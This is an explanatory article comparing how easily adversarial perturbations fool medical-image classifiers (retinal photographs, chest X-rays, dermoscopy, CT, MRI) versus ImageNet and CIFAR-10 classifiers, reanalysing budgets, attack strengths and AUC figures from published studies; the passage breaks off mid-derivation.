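# Are medical images easier to attack than natural images? Adversarial vulnerability compared across imaging domains

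## What does it mean for one kind of image to be easier to attack than another?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker makes carefully chosen changes to a photograph's pixels, too small to see, and a classifier that had named the object correctly gives a different answer, often with high confidence. Most of the research concerns natural images, which are photographs of everyday objects and scenes such as those in ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Developers have since built the same kind of classifier for X-rays, retinal photographs and other medical images, and Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, reported that these medical classifiers fail under smaller changes than natural-image classifiers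 do. Whether they are right depends partly on what "easier to attack" means, and researchers measure it in several ways that can give conflicting results.

### How an attack works

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network turns them into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z, and a last step called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

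p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest p. A network that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung might output 0.97 for "no finding" and 0.03 for "pneumothorax".

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class: about 0.03 if that probability is 0.97, and about 3.5 if it is 0.03. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels. This gives the loss gradient with respect to the image, which has one entry for each of the 150,528 values. Slightly raising a value increases the loss if its entry is positive and decreases it if the entry is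 negative. The larger the entry's magnitude, the more sensitive the network is to that value.

An attack is then a maximisation under a constraint. Write x for the image, y for its true label, θ for the weights and δ for the change:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. The changed image must also stay within the range of valid pixel values. This is the untargeted form of the attack, which accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks one wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so both forms have the same goal.

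Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of that value's gradient entry. Only the sign matters because the budget limits each value separately, so a smaller change at one pixel doesn't allow a larger change at another. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this step would be optimal.

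Goodfellow and his co-authors also explained why such small steps do so much damage. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of all 150,528 values and every weight has size 0.01. Moving each value by 1/255 of its range, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the score by about 5.9. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.015. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives this view some support, reporting a close empirical match between the average size of a network's loss gradients and its vulnerability.

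One long step can still go astray, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a smaller step of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns any value that is more than ε from the original to that limit after each step. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/10 each. To test whether the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

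Two other attacks recur in the medical literature. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, directly reducing the gap between the logits of the right class and a wrong one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs two self-tuning versions of PGD together with two other kinds of attack, one of them black-box.

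All of these attacks are searches, and they can fail to find an adversarial image that exists. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, makes explicit that the share of images that survive an attack is only an upper bound on the share that would survive the best possible attack. The gap can be large. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, they found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. Comparing medical and natural images therefore requires equally strong attacks on both.

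### Budgets and pixel scales

Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets usually appear as fractions of 255. At ε = 1/255, a pixel of value 120 may become 119, 120 or 121. At 8/255, it may become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

In an experiment, pixel values are real numbers, so 120.3 is possible too. Ma and colleagues tested budgets as low as 0.2/255. Saving the image as a normal 8-bit file would erase a change that small to a whole-number pixel, so results at such budgets measure the network's sensitivity more than a practical threat.

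Some authors scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and write the budget as a decimal. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites attacks on CT, mammography and MRI models at ε = 0.004, which is about 1/255 on that scale. A decimal is ambiguous without its scale, because many networks take inputs from −1 to 1, where one step of an 8-bit image is about 0.008. In the ImageNet demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ε of 0.007 is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion.

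The choice of distance also matters, because L2 and L∞ can rank the same changes differently. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both measures. Changing all 150,528 values of a colour picture by 1/255 gives a larger L2 distance, about 1.5, but an L∞ distance of only 0.004, and nobody would notice the change. Most of the medical studies use L∞.

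Attacks on natural images can also succeed with a small budget, so a small budget alone doesn't indicate anything peculiar to medicine. In what they called an extreme example, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by at most one step.

### Three measures of vulnerability

One way to compare two models is by how large the perturbation budget must be before nearly every attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues use a threshold of more than 99% of attacks. The same idea applies to a single image. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) defines an image's robustness radius as the smallest L∞ change that makes the network get that image wrong.

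More often, researchers fix a budget and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Images that the model misclassified before the attack also lower this figure, so it means little without the accuracy on clean images.

The rise in loss is a finer measure because it includes damage that has not yet changed the answer, but it can mislead. In a two-class problem, an attack that lowers the probability of the true class from 0.99 to 0.60 raises the loss by 0.50 but leaves the diagnosis correct. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 on another image makes the diagnosis wrong, even though the loss rises by only 0.20.

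Invented figures for two models show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 95% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | 40% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 25% | 30% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Smallest tested budget that leaves under 1% correct | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Rise in average loss at 1/255 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

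At a budget of 1/255, Model A is much easier to fool than Model B. But a minority of Model A's images resist attack until 8/255, while Model B collapses by the time the budget reaches 4/255, so the smallest-budget measure ranks Model B as easier to attack. Average loss also ranks Model B as easier to attack, even at 1/255. Fewer of its answers change at that budget, but it is nearly certain of the wrong answers it gives, and each one adds a lot to the average.

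The robustness ranking of real models can change with the attack budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers at three budgets. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network kept 62% robust accuracy, against 57% for one trained with a different robust loss. The adversarially trained network fell behind at the larger budgets, with 32% against 43% at 4/255 and 8% against 27% at 8/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the budget for ten ImageNet models under L∞ attack, and each model moved at least two places in the ranking.

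*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concludes that a comparison at one chosen budget cannot fully show how a model performs. If one model's curve lies below the other's at every budget, the ranking by robust accuracy holds regardless of budget, but if the curves cross, a claim that one model is weaker needs to specify the budget.

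The same budget can also be small for one dataset and large for another. Risse and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between images from different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair was 0.88 apart in the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.27 apart in CIFAR-10 and only 0.07 apart in a set of German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is reasonable for testing a digit classifier, but on traffic signs it would let an attacker turn some pictures into genuine pictures of a different sign, and no classifier could be right about both. The medical studies use budgets far smaller than any of these distances, but the example shows that equal budgets don't always make equally hard tests.

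### The images and the networks

Medical images include colour photographs and greyscale reconstructions from a scanner, and doctors use them to answer different questions. The table lists the types that appear in studies of adversarial attacks, with a typical task for each.

| Image | What it records | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photograph (fundoscopy) | Colour picture of the back of the eye | Detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage due to diabetes |
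| Retinal OCT (optical coherence tomography) | Cross-section of the retina's layers, made with light | Detect eye disease |
| Chest X-ray | Greyscale shadow image of the chest | Detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung |
| Dermoscopy | Magnified picture of a skin lesion | Tell melanoma from a benign lesion |
| CT (computed tomography) | Slices of the body, computed from many X-ray views | Detect bleeding in the brain |
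| MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) | Slices of soft tissue, made with magnetic fields and radio waves | Detect a brain tumour or breast cancer |
| Mammogram | X-ray of the breast | Screen for cancer |
| Pathology slide | Stained tissue under a microscope | Detect tumour tissue |

The first, third and fourth of these dominate the early work. CT, MRI and mammography came in through research on cancer imaging, such as *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, and pathology through *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), which attacks a tumour classifier. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists several traits that distinguish medical images from natural ones: each type of scanner has its own range of intensities, the same anatomy recurs from patient to patient, and datasets tend to be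 small and unbalanced.

Because medical datasets are small, developers seldom train a large network from scratch. They usually take one already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 everyday classes, replace its final layer with a new one for the diagnosis, and continue training on medical images. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, for 300 rounds at a low learning rate. They cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels and used three colour channels, even for X-rays. They also reduced each diagnosis to two classes. For example, they merged the five grades of disease in the retinal photographs into "moderate or worse" and the rest.

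Fine-tuning makes medical and natural image classifiers easier to compare, because both can share a network design and even starting weights. But the images, the number of classes and the last stage of training still differ, so a difference in robustness could come from any of them.

### The first medical attacks

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) was one of two studies that year to bring adversarial examples into medical imaging. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in dermoscopy. They attacked the models with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. For the black-box attack, they made the adversarial examples on a separately trained network of the same design and used them against the victim model.

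| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

An accuracy of 0% means that the attack reversed every correct answer, whereas random guessing would score about 50% on balanced two-class data. The networks were also nearly certain of their wrong diagnoses. These results are strong evidence that accurate medical classifiers can be fooled.

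Finlayson and colleagues also argued that medicine may be unusually exposed to attack, but their reasons concern motive and opportunity, not how small a perturbation can fool a network. Insurers and doctors have money at stake in a diagnosis, specialists often disagree about the true answer (which makes tampering hard to spot), and hospitals are slow to update software. Nearly all successful medical systems also start from the same few networks trained on ImageNet, which makes it easier to build an attack on one network and use it on another.

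Their experiment could not have settled that point either. It included no natural-image classifier, and it tested only one budget, at which every white-box score had already reached zero. They give that budget as ε = 0.02 but don't state the pixel scale. This is about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about half that if they run from −1 to 1. Undefended natural-image models also do badly in this range. Risse and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that its robust accuracy was 40% at 1/255 and 1% at 4/255.

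Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, tested whether networks that do equally well on clean medical images also do equally well under attack. For classification, they fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on 1,300 dermoscopy images in ten classes, then attacked each with examples from independently trained models, using FGSM and two other methods. Inception-v4 and the much smaller MobileNet scored 81% and 80% on clean images, but averaged 63% and 56% across the attacks. Inception-v3 fell only from 71% to 64%. They found a similar spread among networks that outline brain structures in MRI scans, where two designs with nearly identical scores on clean scans had very different scores under attack.

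These accuracies are much higher than the zeros in the other study, although both include skin lesions. At least part of the difference comes from the attacks, because Paschali and colleagues made theirs without access to the model under attack and averaged over methods that varied widely in strength. MobileNet kept about 21% accuracy under the worst FGSM attack and more than 65% under every version of the other two methods. Paschali and colleagues ranked network designs on medical data and, like the other study, included no natural images. Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of image the following year.

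## What did the first comparison find, and was it fair to ImageNet?

Ma and colleagues used images from the same three public collections as Finlayson and colleagues, and the same tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in dermoscopy images. Their main addition was a range of perturbation budgets, from 0.2/255 to 5/255, which let them look for the budget at which each classifier fails. They concluded that attacks on medical classifiers succeed below 1/255, while attacks on natural-image classifiers often need more than 8/255. They measured the medical figure themselves but took the natural-image figure from an earlier study.

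### Three diagnoses and four attacks

Ma and colleagues used 75,397 retinal photographs for training and 10,644 for testing. The corresponding numbers were 53,219 and 8,383 for chest X-rays, and 18,438 and 533 for dermoscopy images. The X-rays came from a collection of 112,120 labeled for 14 diseases, with Ma and colleagues sampling only from images whose sole label was "no finding" or "pneumothorax". Each classifier was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

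All four attacks were white-box and untargeted. Besides FGSM, Ma and colleagues used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. BIM started from the original image and took 40 steps of ε/40, while PGD and an L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) each took 20 steps of ε/10. BIM's steps add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if every step moves it the same way. The steps in PGD and CW add up to twice the budget, so a pixel value can reach the limit even if some steps move it the other way.

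| Accuracy at 1/255 | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

The three classifiers are within half a percentage point of each other in every row except FGSM, where the dermoscopy classifier looks far more robust than the other two. PGD had the same budget as FGSM, so nearly all the images that survived FGSM do have an adversarial version within 1/255 of the original, which FGSM's single step missed. The 29.98% therefore reflects the weakness of FGSM more than any property of skin lesions, and the lower figures are better measures of robustness.

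Ma and colleagues appear to have calculated the dermoscopy accuracies under attack using only the images that the network classified correctly beforehand, which were 467 of the 533 test images. The percentages under attack all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 467, but none do out of 533. By this count, 140 images survived FGSM, two survived PGD, and one each survived BIM and CW. Over the whole test set, FGSM would leave about 26% correct instead of 30%. The difference hardly matters when accuracy is near zero, but it matters when comparing these figures with ImageNet results, because an ordinary network misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet images without any attack.

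Ma and colleagues also give exact results for the chest X-rays at a budget of 0.3/255. Accuracy was 16.26% under FGSM, 1.60% under BIM, 0.56% under PGD and 0.49% under CW, and mostly lower still when the task had three or four classes. PGD and CW therefore exceeded 99% success with less than a third of the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. For the other two tasks, the plotted curves show accuracy falling below 1% under the three stronger attacks before the budget reaches 1/255.

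### Where the 8/255 figure came from

Ma and colleagues ran no matching attack on an ImageNet classifier. They write that natural images such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet often need a perturbation of more than 8/255 before targeted attacks generally succeed, citing one figure in an earlier study. That study mainly examined whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being photographed with a phone, but the figure comes from its preliminary tests on images fed directly to the network.

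It plots the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 50,000 validation images under three attacks, with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. FGSM and BIM are untargeted. The third attack is targeted and takes small steps towards the class the network rates least likely for each image. An attack counts as successful when the true class is no longer the network's top answer or, on a second measure, no longer among its top five. The targeted attack can succeed without reaching its target class.

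The figure therefore has no data at the perturbation budgets where the medical classifiers collapsed, and it doesn't cover CIFAR-10. The sentence that cites it also compares untargeted attacks on medical images with targeted attacks on natural ones. The two kinds of attack are equivalent in a two-class task, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for every image, and targeting the least likely of them is about the hardest attack available.

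The older attacks also used few steps at small budgets. The companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in units of 1/255, which gives two or three steps for a budget of 2/255 and ten for 8/255. Ma and colleagues allowed 20 or 40 steps at every budget. Under the older rule, an attack might fail at a small budget because it stopped too early, even though an adversarial image existed.

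FGSM is even less useful for locating a threshold. In the companion paper, the error rate it produced on ImageNet stayed at about 63% to 69% as the budget increased sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Those numbers alone could mislead a reader into thinking that a third of ImageNet pictures can withstand changes of 32/255.

Stronger untargeted attacks produce very different results. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that 50 steps of PGD at 2/255 reduce an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to roughly 0.05%. Ma and colleagues cite this paper for a different point, that datasets with more classes are generally harder to defend.

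### ImageNet classifiers below 1/255

A fair comparison needs untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks at budgets of 1/255 or less. Several groups have since published such results, mostly while comparing network designs. The closest match to the medical experiment is in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* by Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021). They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 224-pixel images, full access to the model and 20 steps of PGD. They report the share of images the network misclassifies under attack, so subtracting that share from 100% gives robust accuracy. The table compares their results with the chest X-ray figures from Ma and colleagues.

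| Budget | ImageNet, PGD | Chest X-ray, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | Chest X-ray, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.0% | 93.99% | 93.0% | 93.99% |
| 0.1/255 | 64.2% | – | 72.5% | – |
| 0.3/255 | 13.7% | 0.56% | 36.9% | 16.26% |
| 0.5/255 | 2.1% | – | 22.4% | – |
| 1/255 | 0.5% | 0.00% | 10.6% | 1.90% |
| 3/255 | 0.0% | – | 6.1% | – |

At 1/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 to 0.5%, about the same as the dermoscopy classifier's 0.43%. The attack reached the 99% threshold that Ma and colleagues chose somewhere between 0.5/255 and 1/255, far below 8/255.

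Benz and colleagues also ran two attacks that look for the smallest successful change, measured in L2 distance. For ResNet-50, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a distance of 0.371, and DeepFool needed 0.287. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, these distances are about 0.24/255 and 0.19/255 per value. Real perturbations are not spread evenly, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale, but they agree with the PGD results.

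Their images came from a 2017 competition set that is easier than ImageNet's own validation images. The same ResNet-50 scores 93.0% on the competition set and 76.1% on the validation images. Networks may also be harder to attack on easier images. Other studies used the ordinary validation images, and some used AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD alone. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on all 50,000 validation images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) used 1,000 test images and a variant of ResNet-50. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, tested larger ResNets at exactly 1/255 with eight steps of PGD. Two of the studies give their budgets as decimals, and the table's conversions assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

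| ImageNet network | Attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 0.26/255 | 76.9% | 17.8% | Bai and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 variant | AutoAttack | 0.26/255 | 77.6% | 13.2% | *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* |
| ResNet-50 variant | AutoAttack | 0.77/255 | 77.6% | 0.2% | *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* |
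| ResNet-101 | PGD, 8 steps | 1/255 | 77.4% | 2.0% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| ResNet-152, four times as wide | PGD, 8 steps | 1/255 | 80.0% | 10.5% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |

The results agree well for networks of similar size. AutoAttack leaves a ResNet-50 or its close relative with 13% to 18% accuracy at about a quarter of 1/255, and with almost none at three-quarters of 1/255. Bhojanapalli and colleagues probably got higher figures partly because their networks were larger and partly because their attack took eight steps of one-eighth of the budget each, which left it no spare steps to make up for one in the wrong direction. They also used larger images, 384 pixels across for most models. At budgets above 1/255, models have little accuracy left to measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, left AutoAttack out of its main tests because nearly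 all models without robust training fell below 10% accuracy under it.

So the natural-image threshold that Ma and colleagues cite is far too high for an untargeted attack. Does any of the gap remain once the attacks are roughly matched?

The two networks differ in vulnerability at budgets below 1/255. Under PGD at 0.3/255, the ImageNet ResNet-50 keeps 13.7% accuracy and the chest X-ray network 0.56%. The two figures are counted differently, and correcting for this widens the gap slightly, because the ImageNet network still gets right about 14.7% of the pictures it classified correctly before the attack. The ImageNet network also keeps more accuracy under FGSM, 36.9% against 16.26%. To defeat the network on 99% of the pictures, PGD needs more than 0.5/255 on ImageNet and at most 0.3/255 on the X-rays, so the ImageNet threshold is at least 1.7 times as high. The published numbers set no upper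 limit on this ratio, because they don't show how far below 0.3/255 the X-ray threshold lies.

This remaining gap is arguably more striking because, based on the number of classes alone, one might have expected the ImageNet network to fail first. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by turning one breed of dog into another, while the attack on the X-rays has only one possible wrong answer.

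The gap could also be wider, depending on the pixel scale used. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1 before feeding them to the network, and they don't say on which scale they measured the budget. If they applied 0.3/255 to the rescaled values, the real change was only 0.15/255 of the usual range. The ImageNet network keeps 64.2% accuracy at 0.1/255 and 13.7% at 0.3/255, so at 0.15/255 it would probably still classify a large share of pictures correctly. The ratio between the two thresholds would then be at least 3.3. The choice of scale matters little at 1/255, because half that budget is enough to reduce the ImageNet network's accuracy to 2.1%.

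Other differences between the experiments could push the comparison either way. Benz and colleagues used the same number of PGD steps as Ma and colleagues, but left the step size at their attack software's default. Their network was also trained directly on ImageNet, whereas the medical networks were trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned for a new task. Two-stage training alone doesn't seem to make a network fragile. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested ResNets trained on a larger set of about 12.8 million images and then fine-tuned on the usual ImageNet classes. These kept 10.5% to 14.4% accuracy at 1/255, compared with 2.0% to 10.5% for the same designs trained on ImageNet alone. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, however, two ResNets with extra pre-training did somewhat worse under AutoAttack than a similar one without it.

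Undefended networks trained on ImageNet can differ from one another by much more than 13 percentage points. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* ran AutoAttack on about 20 of them at 0.26/255. Accuracy ranged from 6.1% for ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, to 59.8% for a vision transformer trained with a method that favours stable solutions. A vision transformer processes a picture as a sequence of patches. But when Bai and colleagues matched a transformer to ResNet-50 in size, clean accuracy and length of training, the two were only about four points apart, at 22.1% and 17.8%.

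Robustness also depends on what the picture shows. When Benz and colleagues tested one transformer at 0.3/255, the attack succeeded on every picture of a screen and on none of the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid. An ImageNet average covers 1,000 classes with very different robustness, so a two-class medical task could fall almost anywhere in that range for reasons that aren't peculiar to medicine.

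The CIFAR-10 results support Ma and colleagues more than the ImageNet results do. Risse and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which kept 40% accuracy at 1/255. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, while the medical images are 224, so this comparison can't separate the effect of an image's subject from the effect of its size.

### A chest X-ray classifier that misses most of the disease

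The only exact medical figures below 1/255 come from the chest X-ray network, which may not have been a good classifier. Its accuracy without attack was 93.99%, but its AUC was only 61.25%.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of diseased images a classifier correctly flags against the share of healthy images it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging an image varies. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not rise when a classifier simply favours the more common class.

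On this measure the network looks weak compared with similar ones. Finlayson and colleagues reported an AUC of 93.7% for pneumothorax with the same network design and X-ray collection. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reported an average of 87.4% with ResNet-50 across six labels in CheXpert, another large X-ray collection.

The 61.25% may not be an AUC in quite the same sense, however. The figures fit a calculation from the network's final yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. The curve then has a single bend, and the area beneath it reduces to a plain average:

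AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the network classifies correctly, and specificity is the share of healthy ones. The dermoscopy results can be used to check whether the reported AUC is the average of the two. BIM left one of the 467 images correctly classified, and Ma and colleagues report an AUC of 0.13%. If this is the average, one correct image in a class of n contributes 1/(2n), so n is about 385 and the other class has 82 images. PGD left two images correctly classified. If there was one in each class, the average is (1/385 + 1/82)/2, or 0.74%, which matches the reported figure. The FGSM result also fits, with 135 images still correctly classified in the larger class and five in the smaller.

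An AUC based on final answers is usually lower than one based on scores. A network may rank X-rays quite well but have a badly chosen threshold, so the 61.25% doesn't prove that this network had learned little about collapsed lungs. It does measure the network's final answers, which are what the attacks changed.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the class counts, which Ma and colleagues don't report. Before the attack, the network classified 7,879 of the 8,383 test X-rays correctly. FGSM left about 150 of these correct, or 1.90%, while the AUC under FGSM was 0.96%, almost exactly half as large. That can happen only if practically all the X-rays still classified correctly belonged to one class and that class made up nearly all the original correct answers. Allowing for rounding, between about 7,770 and 7,850 of the original correct answers were "no finding", and only about 25 to 110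 were "pneumothorax". Given the clean AUC of 61.25%, the test set must have contained between 90 and 430 X-rays with pneumothorax.

A program that ignored the image and always answered "no finding" would therefore have scored about 95% to 99% on this test set. The trained network detected only about a quarter of the collapsed lungs and raised enough false alarms to score lower, at 93.99%.

Nearly all the X-rays that the network had classified correctly were healthy, so an accuracy of 0% under attack means that tiny changes made it report a collapsed lung in almost every healthy chest. The result gives little evidence about whether an attack could hide a real collapsed lung, because the network found so few of them in the first place. The program that always answers "no finding" would keep its accuracy of 95% to 99% under any attack, so robust accuracy on such an unbalanced test set means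 little unless the classifier can also detect collapsed lungs.

Poor skill alone doesn't explain the fragility. The other two networks were better classifiers, with AUCs of 81.91% and 78.74%, and they also fell below 1% accuracy before the budget reached 1/255. On dermoscopy, the same reconstruction puts 398 of the 533 test images in the larger class, so always giving the more common answer would score about 75%, well below the network's 87.62%. Finlayson and colleagues' X-ray network was much better at the task, and its accuracy also dropped to zero, although at a far larger budget. The finding that medical classifiers break at tiny budgets therefore doesn't depend on the weak X-ray network, but the estimate of how much sooner they break than an ImageNet ResNet-50 does depend on it, because the 0.56% at 0.3/255 is that network's result.

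## Does the gap remain when the network and the attack are the same, and how much is image size?

Ma and colleagues took their natural-image figure from a study that used different attacks. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, avoided that problem by using the same attack settings on medical and non-medical classifiers of the same design. The gap remained, and their medical networks failed at perturbation budgets roughly a tenth as large as their CIFAR-10 network did. But two of their three sets of medical images were 224 pixels wide, while the CIFAR-10 images were only 32, and an attacker who can change more pixels can do more damage with the same budget.

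### Five classifiers under one attack

Joel and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of VGG16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet. They trained three to recognise malignant lung nodules on CT, malignant lesions on mammograms and tumours on brain MRI, respectively. For comparison, they trained the other two on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They attacked all five with PGD, using ten steps of ε/4. They give the budgets (ε) as decimals, and 0.004 is about 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

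| Accuracy | Lung CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image width in pixels | 224 | 116 | 224 | 32 | 32 |
| No attack | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% | 86.13% | 99.13% |
| PGD at 0.001 | 41.84% | 45.36% | 61.36% | 85.29% | 99.06% |
| PGD at 0.002 | 26.92% | 27.68% | 24.32% | 81.93% | 99.05% |
| PGD at 0.004 | 25.64% | 23.93% | 6.36% | 71.90% | 99.01% |
| PGD at 0.006 | 25.64% | 23.57% | 6.36% | 59.98% | 98.92% |

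These figures come from the June 2021 preprint. An earlier version, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*, used 1,702 CT images instead of 2,600. The study appeared in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in 2022 as *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. The same group's 2023 follow-up, *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, reports the same CT and mammogram accuracies at 0.004 but slightly different MRI accuracies, 92.4% before the attack and 7.65% after it.

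At 0.004 the attack had reversed practically every answer on all three medical tasks. The MRI network's accuracy at that point is 6.36%, the same as its error rate before the attack. The mammogram network's accuracy levels off at exactly its original error rate, 23.57%, and the CT network's stops about one point above its own. This pattern fits an attack that pushes each image away from the network's first answer, right or wrong. With only two classes, every correct answer then becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes correct. The final accuracies range from 6% to 26% because the classifiers differed in accuracy before the attack, so the MRI network's larger fall does not show that it is more fragile.

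The share of answers reversed is therefore a better measure. If c is the accuracy without attack and f the share reversed, and if right and wrong answers change equally often, the accuracy under attack is

a = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)f, so f = (c − a) / (2c − 1)

At a perturbation size of 0.001, the share of answers that change is 66% for CT, 59% for mammograms and 37% for MRI. The MRI network is the hardest of the three to attack. By interpolation, half its answers change at about 0.0013, while the other two networks reach that point before 0.001. Joel and colleagues report that PGD made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify most images only at sizes above 0.01, and the MNIST network only above 0.07. The perturbation needed for CIFAR-10 is therefore about eight times as large as for MRI, and more than ten times as large as for CT and mammograms.

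### How much damage extra pixels allow

The weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples also shows how the damage can grow with image size. Write the score as s = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the d pixel values and the sign of s decides between two answers. A budget of ε can shift the score by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

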